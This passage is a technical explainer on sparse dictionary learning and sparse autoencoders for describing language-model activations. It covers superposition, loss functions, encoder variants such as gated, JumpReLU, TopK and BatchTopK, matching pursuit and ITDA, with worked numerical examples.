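# Sparse dictionaries and sparse autoencoders for describing neural network activations

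## What is being described, and why with a dictionary?

A neural network such as a language model passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers whose meaning no programmer chose. Sparse dictionary learning describes those lists. Researchers collect many of them from one layer and fit a set of template vectors, called the dictionary, so that a weighted sum of a few templates approximates each list. They hope the templates will be easier to read than the raw numbers, with one standing for legal terms, for example, and another for French text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that does this fitting, and it has been the usual tool for large models since 2023. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

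### Activations, directions and subspaces

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a layer produces a vector of d numbers, called the layer's activation at that position. In BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, d is 768. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, it is 512. Image networks work in much the same way, with patches of the picture in place of tokens.

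Most language models are transformers, and a transformer builds its activations by addition. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. An attention block brings in information from other tokens. Then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that treats each token separately, transforms what is there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer ℓ as

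h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the stream after attention has made its addition. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Unrolled back to the input, it shows that the activation at any layer equals the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added. So an activation is already a sum, but of terms that are just as hard to read as the total. A dictionary offers a different sum for the same vector.

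An activation is a vector, or arrow, in a space of d dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector of length one, and the projection of an activation onto it, the dot product of the two, measures how far the activation extends in that direction. A single neuron is the special case where the direction runs along one coordinate axis. The span of a set of vectors is the subspace made up of all their weighted sums. For example, two vectors that are not parallel span a plane. A layer's activations mostly lie in or near a subspace with fewer than d dimensions, called the activation subspace. A dictionary rebuilds an activation as a weighted sum of templates, so it can only rebuild the part that lies in the templates' span.

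### What principal component analysis gives

The standard tool for finding the activation subspace is principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the mean activation and finds the direction along which the activations vary most. It then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, until it has an orthogonal basis for the whole space, ordered by variance. Of all k-dimensional subspaces, the one spanned by the first k components approximates the centered activations with the least squared error.

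PCA is much worse at supplying readable axes. Infinitely many sets of axes span the same subspace, and PCA picks orthogonal axes that each capture as much of the remaining variance as possible. There is no obvious reason for the directions that represent concepts to meet either condition. Two related properties of a text may well have directions less than 90 degrees apart, and PCA cannot return such a pair.

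Another problem with PCA is that it uses only the correlations between pairs of numbers, so it misses structure in images such as edges and lines, which are relations among at least three points. Olshausen and Field (1996) demonstrated this in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*. They took a picture of squiggly lines, recorded the joint statistics of every pair of pixels within an eight-pixel radius, and synthesised a new image from those statistics. The new image lost the lines, whereas statistics over whole blocks of three by three pixels preserved them.

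The components PCA finds can be an artefact of sampling. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, computed the principal components of 400,000 patches of natural images and got wave patterns of different frequencies. Patches from a hand-drawn tiger gave similar waves. Patches cut from arbitrary positions have statistics that do not depend on position, and that property alone produces waves. This argument does not carry over to language activations, but there too a component can account for a lot of variance without corresponding to anything a person would name.

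### Neurons, directions and superposition

Interpreting neurons one at a time, without PCA, sometimes works, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a report from the AI company Anthropic, gives two examples. A neuron in the vision network Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

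There is even less reason to expect readable coordinates in the residual stream. Inside an MLP, a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each neuron separately, and this sets the neuron axes apart from other directions. No comparable operation singles out the axes of the residual stream. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to interpret the individual dimensions of BERT's layers and found that they were not meaningful.

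If the meaningful units are not neurons, they might be directions that combine many neurons, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. It predicts that each concept has a fixed direction, that projecting an activation onto this direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding the direction to the activation shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. A strong version holds that all concepts work this way, so that an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, while a weak version holds only that some do. Barez and colleagues interpret the evidence as supporting the weak version, because simple linear classifiers and edits along single directions succeed often enough, but as counting against the strong one, because there are known cases of nonlinear and multi-dimensional representation.

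A further hypothesis, superposition, is that a layer represents more features (properties that the network itself tracks) than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must overlap, and a readout along one of them picks up interference from the others. This interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

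The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose both features are nonnegative and are stored as the single number h = f₁ − f₂. If at most one feature is present, the positive part of h gives f₁ and the positive part of −h gives f₂, with no error. Errors occur only when both are present, which happens less often as the features become rarer. The readout has to be nonlinear. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a ReLU readout of two features in one dimension approaches perfect recovery as the features become sparser, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Theoretical models with many features show the same gap. A single linear map that can recover every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number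 active, while a method that searches for a sparse solution needs a width roughly proportional to that number.

Together, the two hypotheses specify a dictionary. If features are directions, a list of vectors is the right way to describe them. If features outnumber dimensions, the list must be overcomplete, with more than d vectors. If superposition works only because few features are present at once, few entries should be active for any given activation.

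Superposition remains contested, and polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because they can arise without it. In a layer with two neurons, two features can lie at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, although the layer has a dimension for each. Polysemantic neurons can also arise when the layer has no way to use superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that fires for both.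 When Bricken and colleagues trained real models with only one neuron active at a time, the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

Readable templates in a dictionary do not prove that there is superposition either, since dictionary methods can find them where there is none, and some researchers argued in 2026 that the field had misdiagnosed the problem. The answer mainly affects how large the dictionary needs to be. If features are merely rotated away from the neurons, one still has to look for directions, but needs no more of them than the layer has dimensions.

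### The general problem

Stated generally, the task is this. Given many activations x, find a matrix D whose m columns are the templates, called atoms, and for each x a vector z of m coefficients, such that

x ≈ Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

In practice there is often a constant vector added on the right, to absorb the mean.

When there are more atoms than dimensions, the equation alone does not determine z. Suppose a plane has three atoms of length one, pointing east, north and north-east. The point (1, 1) is one unit of east plus one of north, but it is also about 1.41 units of north-east, and infinitely many other combinations of the three atoms give the same point. Choosing one combination requires a constraint on z. A preference for few non-zero coefficients selects the north-east atom alone.

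The natural way to express this preference is to minimise the squared error ‖x − Dz‖² plus a penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients. The average of that number over many activations is called L0. Finding the best small subset of atoms is computationally intractable in general, so many methods instead penalise the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. In the example, that sum is 2 for east plus north and 1.41 for north-east, so this penalty also favours north-east. It requires a limit on the length of the atoms, because otherwise one could reduce the penalty by shrinking every coefficient and stretching every atom to compensate, without making the coefficients any sparser.

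Several older methods turn out to be the same factorisation under other rules, as Mairal and colleagues set out:

| Method | Rule for the atoms | Rule for the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | At right angles to one another | None |
| K-means clustering | None | One coefficient is 1, the rest are 0 |
| Sparse dictionary learning | Length at most 1 | Penalty on the sum of absolute values |
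| Archetypal analysis | Each is a weighted average of data points | Non-negative, summing to 1 |

The rule for the coefficients matters as much as the atoms. K-means replaces each activation with its nearest atom. Sparse dictionary learning lets an activation combine several atoms at any strength. Archetypal analysis uses a simplex code, in which the coefficients are nonnegative and sum to one, so the reconstructed activation is always a weighted average of the atoms.

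### From image patches to language models

The modern history begins with *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996), which fitted 192 templates to patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. The only requirements were accurate reconstruction and sparse coefficients. After about 400,000 patches, most templates had become small edge-like patterns, each with its own position, angle and scale, much like the patterns to which cells in the primary visual cortex respond. The reconstruction error was 10 per cent of the image variance. In tests on artificial images made from known sparse components, the method recovered those components even when they overlapped. This check is hard to repeat on a trained network because nobody knows the true components. The 1996 dictionary had fewer templates than a patch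 has pixels. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) took up the case where templates outnumber the effective dimensions of the input.

Engineers adopted the idea to remove noise from images and fill in missing parts, and better algorithms followed. Fitting D and z together is difficult, but fitting either one is manageable while the other stays fixed, so most methods alternate between them. K-SVD, which Michal Aharon and colleagues published in 2006, became a standard method. It generalises k-means, first finding a few coefficients for each data point and then revising the atoms one at a time.

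Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to language in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. They studied word embeddings, which give each word a single vector whatever the context. They argued that the vector for a word with several senses, such as "tie", is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if each were a separate word, with weights that depend on how often each sense occurs. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words and retrained the embeddings. When there were few such pairs, the cosine similarity between the predicted and learned vectors was about 0.9 (1 would be a perfect match).

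They then used K-SVD to fit about 2,000 atoms to 300-dimensional embeddings, with at most five atoms per word. The words nearest to the five atoms for "tie" were trousers and blouse; season and teams; scoreline and goalless; wires and cables; and, less plausibly, operatic and soprano. The last one or two of a word's five atoms were often mistakes like this, and about 100 of the atoms looked meaningless. In a test of picking a word's true senses from 20 candidates, the method did about as well as non-native speakers of English.

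Yun and colleagues moved from fixed word vectors to the activations of a transformer, where a word's vector depends on its sentence. They fitted one dictionary with non-negative coefficients to all the layers of BERT at once. One atom responded to the word "left". Its strongest examples mixed several senses at the input, but by layer 4 they were all the verb, as in "he left the house". A classifier using only this atom's coefficient told the verb from the other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a BERT model trained for this task. Another atom came to respond to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as inches followed by centimetres. None of its 200 strongest examples fitted that pattern at layer 6, but 95.5 per cent did at layer 10. This evidence is limited because the strongest examples show little about what an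 atom does when its coefficient is small.

Classical algorithms solve a separate optimisation problem for every activation, which becomes impractical with billions of activations. An SAE avoids this by learning a function that predicts the coefficients directly. Bricken and colleagues also made the switch because they worried that the classical algorithms might be "too strong" and find structure that the network, with its much simpler operations, could not use.

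Two groups published SAE results in the autumn of 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied the residual streams of two Pythia models. They had a language model describe each atom from examples, then scored how well the description predicted the atom's coefficient on other text. On average, SAE atoms scored higher than single coordinates, random directions, principal components and the output of independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent coefficients. The advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE had almost no lead. Bricken and colleagues studied a smaller model, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and fitted dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms to 8 billion activations.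 Most of their detailed analysis concerns one dictionary of 4,096 atoms.

By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were applying SAEs to models with billions of parameters, and the dictionaries had grown to millions of atoms.

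## How does a sparse autoencoder work?

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies an activation by a matrix and applies a simple non-linear function to get the coefficients. The decoder multiplies the coefficients by a second matrix, whose columns are the atoms, to reconstruct the activation. Training adjusts both matrices together so that the reconstructions are close to the original activations while most coefficients are zero.

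For an example small enough to check by hand, suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three atoms of length one: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation x = (1.2, 1.6) is twice d₃, so its sparsest exact code is (0, 0, 2).

### From activation to reconstruction

Researchers first run the language model over a large body of text and record one layer's activation at every token. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) used between hundreds of millions and billions of activations. Because activations from the same document are correlated, the researchers shuffled them in a large buffer before drawing batches of 4,096. Many groups also rescale the activations. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an OpenAI paper on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues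 (2024) centered each activation by subtracting the mean of its own coordinates, then scaled the result to length one.

The SAE next centres the activations by subtracting a constant vector b before encoding and adding it back after decoding. The average activation is usually not zero, and centring avoids using atoms to represent what every activation shares. Training adjusts b from a starting point such as the mean of the data, which *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) uses when applying an SAE to a model of molecules. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) starts from the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Some SAEs skip the subtraction without loss, because W(x − b) equals Wx − Wb and the encoder's biases can include the constant −Wb.

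The whole computation is

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

where W is the encoder matrix, c holds one bias per latent, D is the dictionary and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each row of W acts as a detector. Its dot product with the centred activation, plus the bias, is the latent's pre-activation, and ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero. A latent fires when its coefficient is above zero.

In the example, if b and c are zero and the encoder is tied, meaning that each detector is the same vector as its atom, the pre-activations are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. All are positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and the decoder returns 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂ + 2d₃ = (2.4, 3.2), which is twice x. The third term equals x, and the first two terms add up to x again. Overlapping atoms cause this double counting, and training has to find weights and biases that reduce it.

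### The loss, and why it shrinks coefficients

The original loss for language-model SAEs adds a sparsity penalty to the squared error:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖z‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. With λ = 0.1, four possible codes for x compare as follows:

| Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | L1 norm | Loss |
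|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6, 2) | (2.4, 3.2) | 4 | 4.8 | 4.48 |
| (1.2, 1.6, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| (0, 0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| (0, 0, 1.95) | (1.17, 1.56) | 0.0025 | 1.95 | 0.1975 |

The penalty makes the third atom a better choice than the first two, as intended, but it also makes the code with the lowest loss slightly wrong. If only the third latent is active, with coefficient a, the loss is (2 − a)² + 0.1a, which is smallest at a = 1.95. In general, an atom that is active alone gets a coefficient λ/2 below its true value. This bias, called shrinkage, doesn't make the code sparser, because the coefficient is still non-zero.

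Shrinkage can be large. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured it by finding the single factor that would best rescale all of an SAE's reconstructions. For a ReLU SAE on layer 20 of Google's Gemma-7B, the reconstructions had to grow by about 29 per cent with about 10 active latents per token, and by 14 per cent with about 28.

The L1 penalty requires a limit on the length of the atoms, usually imposed by rescaling every column of D to length one after each training step. Multiplying each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its atom makes this limit unnecessary.

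Training uses ordinary gradient descent. Each step encodes and decodes a batch, computes the loss and adjusts W, c, D and b slightly to lower it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that progress levelled off after just over a billion tokens. Larger dictionaries need more tokens. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion for an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and found that doubling the number of latents multiplied the tokens needed for convergence by about 1.6. Some variants measure the loss on the network's output, and Matryoshka SAEs use nested dictionaries, but the core of the loss is still usually squared error.

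### Dead latents

A latent that never fires is called dead, and it gets no training signal from this loss. Its coefficient is zero, so small changes to its detector or its atom do not affect the reconstruction, and gradient descent updates neither. The cut-off for counting a latent as dead is a convention that varies between papers. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens without firing, while *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses 100 training steps for GPT-2 and 1,000 for the Mistral model.

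Without any remedy, up to 90 per cent of the latents died in Gao and colleagues' tests, which wasted computation and made the reconstruction substantially worse. They also cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive. The share that stays alive is hard to predict. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' runs on layer 20 of Gemma-7B, SAEs of the same size had from 3 to over 99 per cent of their latents alive, depending on the penalty and the learning rate.

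The first widely used remedy for dead latents was resampling, which Bricken and colleagues applied in 2023. It gives dead latents new starting weights at intervals during training. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* resamples at most 2 per cent of latents in a round. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth after each round and raised it again over the next 1,000 steps. They also found that resampling changed both the sparsity and the accuracy of the SAE, which made it harder to compare settings.

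Gao and colleagues replaced resampling with two other measures. They start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each detector initially points along its own atom. They also add an auxiliary loss

L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²

where e = x − x̂ is the error that the live latents leave and ê is a reconstruction of that error from the dead latents with the largest pre-activations. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual settings as 512 dead latents and a weight of 1/32. To see the effect in the example, suppose that the third latent is dead and that only one latent may be active. The best remaining choice is 1.6 on d₂, which leaves an error of (1.2, 0). The auxiliary loss trains the third latent on this error, so its weights start to move again. With both measures, 7 per cent of the latents were dead in the SAE with 16 million.

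This auxiliary loss has become a standard part of the method. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) extends it to latents that fire too rarely but are not yet dead. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the outputs of a network's layers instead of rebuilding an activation.

### Deciding which latents fire

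In a ReLU encoder, a latent's bias affects both whether it fires and how strongly, which causes trouble when atoms overlap. On x, the second latent has a pre-activation of 1.6 although the best code does not use d₂. A bias of −1.6 would stop it from firing. But on the activation (0, 2), where d₂ is exactly the right atom, the same bias would cut its coefficient from 2 to 0.4. The newer rules separate the two effects by either keeping a pre-activation p unchanged or setting it to zero.

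| Rule | Coefficient | What sets the sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | p if p > 0, otherwise 0 | Penalty on the sum of coefficients |
| Gated | p if p > 0 and a separate gate is open, otherwise 0 | Penalty on the gates |
| JumpReLU | p if p > θ, otherwise 0 | Penalty on the number of active latents |
| TopK | p if among the k largest for this activation, otherwise 0 | k |
| BatchTopK | p if among the n × k largest in a batch of n activations, otherwise 0 | k, as an average |

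Other rules, such as sparsemax, make the coefficients sum to one.

**Gated SAEs.** Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the encoder two paths. One path opens or closes a gate for each latent, and the other estimates the coefficient:

z = 1[W_gate(x − b) + c_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b) + c_mag)

The first factor is 1 where the gate is open and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The two paths use the same directions and differ only in scale and bias, so the second path adds few parameters. In the example, adding gate biases of −1.7 to 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 gives −0.5, −0.1 and 0.3. Only the third gate opens, and the other path, which has no such bias, returns the full 2.0.

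The L1 penalty applies only to the gates, so it does not shrink the coefficients. But an on-off gate has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so training applies the penalty to the positive part of the gates' pre-activations. It also adds a loss that measures how well a frozen copy of the decoder rebuilds the activation from those same values. Running the decoder twice raises the compute for a training step by 50 per cent.

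To measure accuracy, the researchers replaced the real activations with reconstructions and recorded how much worse the language model's predictions became. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for comparable accuracy. The ReLU SAEs had 50 per cent more latents in total, to make the training compute equal. Removing shrinkage explains only a small part of this gain. When the researchers froze a ReLU SAE's directions and retrained only the scale and bias of its coefficients, the shrinkage went away but a large gap remained, so the gated SAE must also have learned better directions.

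**JumpReLU.** With shared directions, a gated encoder is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a jump in place of the ReLU. In the example, a threshold θ of 1.7 again gives (0, 0, 2). Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, kept the jump and replaced the gated loss with a simpler one:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of non-zero coefficients. A penalty on the count does not depend on the size of the coefficients, so there is no reason for them to shrink.

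The threshold θ is hard to train. For any single activation, a tiny change in θ almost never changes the loss, so the gradient is zero. But raising θ slightly does change the average loss over many activations, because a few pre-activations lie just above θ and their latents drop out. Dropping a latent changes the squared error and removes a penalty of λ. The gradient of the average loss is the average net change per dropped latent, multiplied by the density of pre-activations at θ. Training estimates this gradient from the pre-activations in a narrow window around θ. For example, if the second latent's threshold is just below 1.6, the code for x is (0, 1.6, 2) and the squared error is 2.56. Raising the threshold past 1.6 removes both the error and a penalty of λ, so gradient descent raises it.

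On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs were more accurate than gated ones at equal sparsity, and as good as or slightly better than TopK. They had few dead latents, even without resampling or an auxiliary loss. However, they require choosing two more settings (the initial threshold and the width of the window), and they had more latents that fire on over 10 per cent of tokens than gated SAEs did. These latents are harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06 per cent of the dictionary.

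**TopK.** Gao and colleagues used a rule that Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013. It keeps only the k largest pre-activations, so L0 is k. It needs no sparsity penalty, so there is no λ to tune and the main loss is the squared error. With k = 1, the example comes out exactly right.

To test for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept the latents that an encoder had selected and searched for the coefficients that would minimise the reconstruction error. These coefficients were larger on average than the encoder's in ReLU SAEs, as shrinkage would predict, but not in TopK SAEs. Using the improved coefficients closed only part of the gap between the two kinds of SAE, so here too shrinkage explains only part of TopK's advantage.

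The main drawback of TopK is that every activation gets the same number of latents, however much there is to describe. With k = 2, the code for x becomes (0, 1.6, 2), and the unneeded second latent causes a squared error of 2.56. TopK SAEs also adapt to the k used in training, so their reconstructions get worse if they use many more latents afterwards. Adding a second loss term with 4k latents fixes this but slightly reduces accuracy at the original k.

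**BatchTopK**, from Bussmann and colleagues, lets the activations in a batch share a budget of coefficients. Suppose the budget is three and the batch contains x and the activation (3, 1). Under the tied encoder, the pre-activations of (3, 1) are 3, 1 and 2.6. The three largest values in the batch are 3, 2.6 and 2.0, so (3, 1) gets two latents and x gets one. In GPT-2 small, some activations used a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the activations that used very few latents came from the start-of-text marker, which carries little information.

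A latent's coefficient should not depend on which other activations are in the batch. After training, BatchTopK therefore switches to a fixed threshold, which is the smallest value kept in each batch, averaged over a number of batches. The finished SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents.

At equal average sparsity, BatchTopK was more accurate than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Against JumpReLU the results were mixed. BatchTopK won on GPT-2 small. On Gemma it had the lower squared error throughout, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest setting, k = 16. Its practical advantage is that one can choose the average L0 in advance, whereas the usual JumpReLU loss requires trying several values of λ. (*Jumping Ahead* also describes a modified penalty that steers L0 towards a target.)

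The case against ReLU with L1 is strong because several groups found the same weakness on different models. The ranking of the newer rules is much less certain because the groups that proposed them ran most of the comparisons, the margins are small, and the order changes with the model and the measure. BatchTopK is still used, for example for every SAE trained in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

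### What a single pass can miss

An SAE's encoder is a single learned function that replaces a separate search for each activation's code, which statisticians call amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best codes available with the same dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states formally that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each activation.

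No ReLU encoder can return the correct code for every positive multiple of each of the three atoms d₁, d₂ and d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂. On multiples of d₃, the third latent must equal the multiple, so its bias must be zero and its detector w must satisfy w·d₃ = 1. On multiples of d₁ and d₂, it must be zero, so neither w·d₁ nor w·d₂ can be positive. But then w·d₃ cannot be positive either, which contradicts w·d₃ = 1. A jump threshold helps only over a limited range. A threshold of 1.7 gives the right code for 2d₃, but for 4d₃ the pre-activations are 2.4, 3.2 and 4, so all three latents fire.

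TopK with k = 1 and a tied encoder reconstructs every multiple of a single atom, because the matching atom always has the largest dot product. But the encoder gets the coefficients wrong when an activation needs two overlapping atoms. For (3, 1), TopK with k = 2 keeps 3 on d₁ and 2.6 on d₃, which gives (4.56, 2.08). Coefficients of 2.25 and 1.25 on the same atoms would reconstruct the point exactly. The encoder computes each coefficient without accounting for the other atom, so it counts their overlap twice.

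O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder made of one linear map and a fixed non-linearity must get some sparse codes wrong. The theorem assumes that N possible sources, at most K of them active at once (with K at least 2), are mixed linearly into M dimensions, where M is smaller than N but large enough for a full search to recover the sources. The encoder's pre-activations are a linear function of M numbers, so they span at most M dimensions, while the sparse codes span all N. The theorem covers every possible sparse combination, so it doesn't establish how often a trained encoder goes wrong on the combinations that actually occur.

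Experiments by O'Neill and colleagues give some idea of the size of the gap. Iterative sparse coding matched the true codes over 10 per cent better than an SAE did, as measured by correlation, on artificial eight-dimensional data with 16 sources, three of them active. They then trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on layer 9 of GPT-2 small. Replacing the linear encoder with a one-hidden-layer MLP reduced the normalised squared error from 0.061 to 0.055 and active latents from about 36 to 31, but doubled the share of dead latents from 11 to 22 per cent. Iterative sparse coding had a higher error, 0.070, with about 19 effectively active latents, but they had not optimised it for data on this scale. They did not test TopK or JumpReLU encoders.

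Bricken and colleagues worried that an overly strong algorithm might find structure that the network cannot use, and this worry applies to these encoders too. O'Neill and colleagues reply that an activation is the product of many rounds of attention and MLPs, so a single linear step may be too restrictive. They also found that a language model's descriptions predicted the firing of the MLP encoder's latents more accurately than that of the SAE's latents, with median F1 scores of 0.83 and about 0.6. They could not explain the size of this difference, and they based each description on the examples that activated the latent most strongly. Even if a latent is easy to describe, the network may not use it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues regard the question as open.

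Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept trained dictionaries but replaced their encoders with gradient pursuit, an iterative search. This improved reconstructions less for gated SAEs than for ReLU SAEs, so the gated encoder was already closer to the best reconstruction its dictionary allowed. When the search could use only 10 atoms per activation, ReLU SAE dictionaries trained with about 100 active latents gave better reconstructions than those trained with about 10. The best sparsity level for training atoms may therefore differ from the best level for using them.

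### Matching pursuit as an encoder

Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang published in 1993, avoids double counting by choosing atoms one at a time. It keeps a residual r, the part of the activation not yet explained, and repeats three steps:

1. Find the atom with the largest dot product with r.
2. Use that dot product as the atom's coefficient.
3. Subtract the atom's contribution from r.

For (3, 1), the first choice is d₁ with a coefficient of 3, which leaves a residual of (0, 1). The dot products are now 0, 1 and 0.8, so the second choice is d₂ with a coefficient of 1, which leaves a residual of zero. The third atom's dot product fell from 2.6 to 0.8 after the first step because d₁ already accounts for the part of the input that contributed the other 1.8.

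After each step, the residual is at right angles to the atom just chosen. By Pythagoras, its squared length falls by the square of the coefficient, here from 10 to 1 to 0, so the error can never rise. But the method is greedy and can miss the best code. On (1, 1), it first gives d₃ a coefficient of 1.4, then gives d₁ a coefficient of 0.16. This leaves an error of (0, −0.12), although d₁ + d₂ would have been exact.

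Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built an SAE called MP-SAE, whose encoder runs a fixed number of these steps, and trained the dictionary through them. The encoder uses the atoms themselves as detectors, so MP-SAE has half the parameters of an ordinary SAE. Their main argument is that ordinary SAEs tend towards nearly orthogonal atoms, even where the underlying concepts are correlated, because a single pass can recover a code reliably only if the atoms overlap little.

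On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, MP-SAE's atoms overlapped more than those of the other SAEs, but the atoms it selected for any one image overlapped less. The early steps tended to select atoms that looked like whole digits, and later steps added pen strokes. With 10 active atoms, MP-SAE's accuracy kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the other SAEs levelled off. It also explained more variance at equal sparsity on activations from four large vision models: SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT. A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), used artificial data in which concepts form a tree, with directions that overlap within a level and are orthogonal between levels. Only MP-SAE preserved both the overlap within levels and the orthogonality between them.

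MP-SAE also lets users change the number of active atoms after training. Each additional step reduces the error or leaves it unchanged, whereas a TopK SAE often gets worse with many more active latents than it had in training. However, MP-SAE is slower because every step compares the residual with the whole dictionary, and the steps have to run one after another. Ten steps take roughly as much computation as ten passes through an ordinary encoder.

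### Stored activations as atoms

Inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA) uses matching pursuit to reduce the compute needed for training. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, point out that an SAE can be larger than the model it describes. The largest published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have almost 5 billion parameters, while the model itself has 2 billion.

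ITDA builds its dictionary from the activations themselves, without gradient descent. It starts with a few common activations as atoms and goes through the training data, using matching pursuit to reconstruct each activation from the current dictionary. If the squared error exceeds a chosen limit, ITDA scales the activation to length one and adds it as a new atom. Suppose the dictionary contains only d₁ and d₂, the code may use one atom, and the limit is 1. The best code for x is 1.6 on d₂, with a squared error of 1.44, so ITDA adds x/2 = (0.6, 0.8), which is the missing third atom. A lower limit gives a larger dictionary and more accurate reconstructions.

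ITDA takes about 1 per cent of the time and data needed to train an SAE. On GPT-2 small it took eight minutes on average, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE. Leask and colleagues also used it to build dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on a single consumer graphics card, from a million activations they had already collected. At the time, the largest model with openly available SAEs had 27 billion parameters.

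ITDA's reconstructions are generally less accurate than those of SAEs. On two Pythia models, ITDA mostly did better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it did much worse than the available SAEs. Leask and colleagues do not recommend it as a general replacement where good SAEs already exist.

Every ITDA atom is labelled with the token and prompt that produced it, so models can be compared by counting the labels their dictionaries share, even if their activation spaces have nothing in common. Leask and colleagues tested this by matching each layer to its counterpart across copies of GPT-2 small trained from different random starting points. Label overlap picked the right layer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for linear CKA, a standard similarity measure.

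The labels are less reliable as descriptions of what an atom responds to. In the dictionary for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, an atom stored from the token "surprising" responded to words about surprise. But another, stored from the token "a", responded most strongly to offers to help students with their homework. The prompt it came from was also about homework help, but the label doesn't show whether the token or its context matters.

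## What changes when coefficients behave like a softmax?

In the encoders described so far, a coefficient can take any non-negative value, however large the others are. A softmax instead turns a list of scores into a simplex code, whose coefficients sum to one, so a larger coefficient for one atom means a smaller total for the rest.

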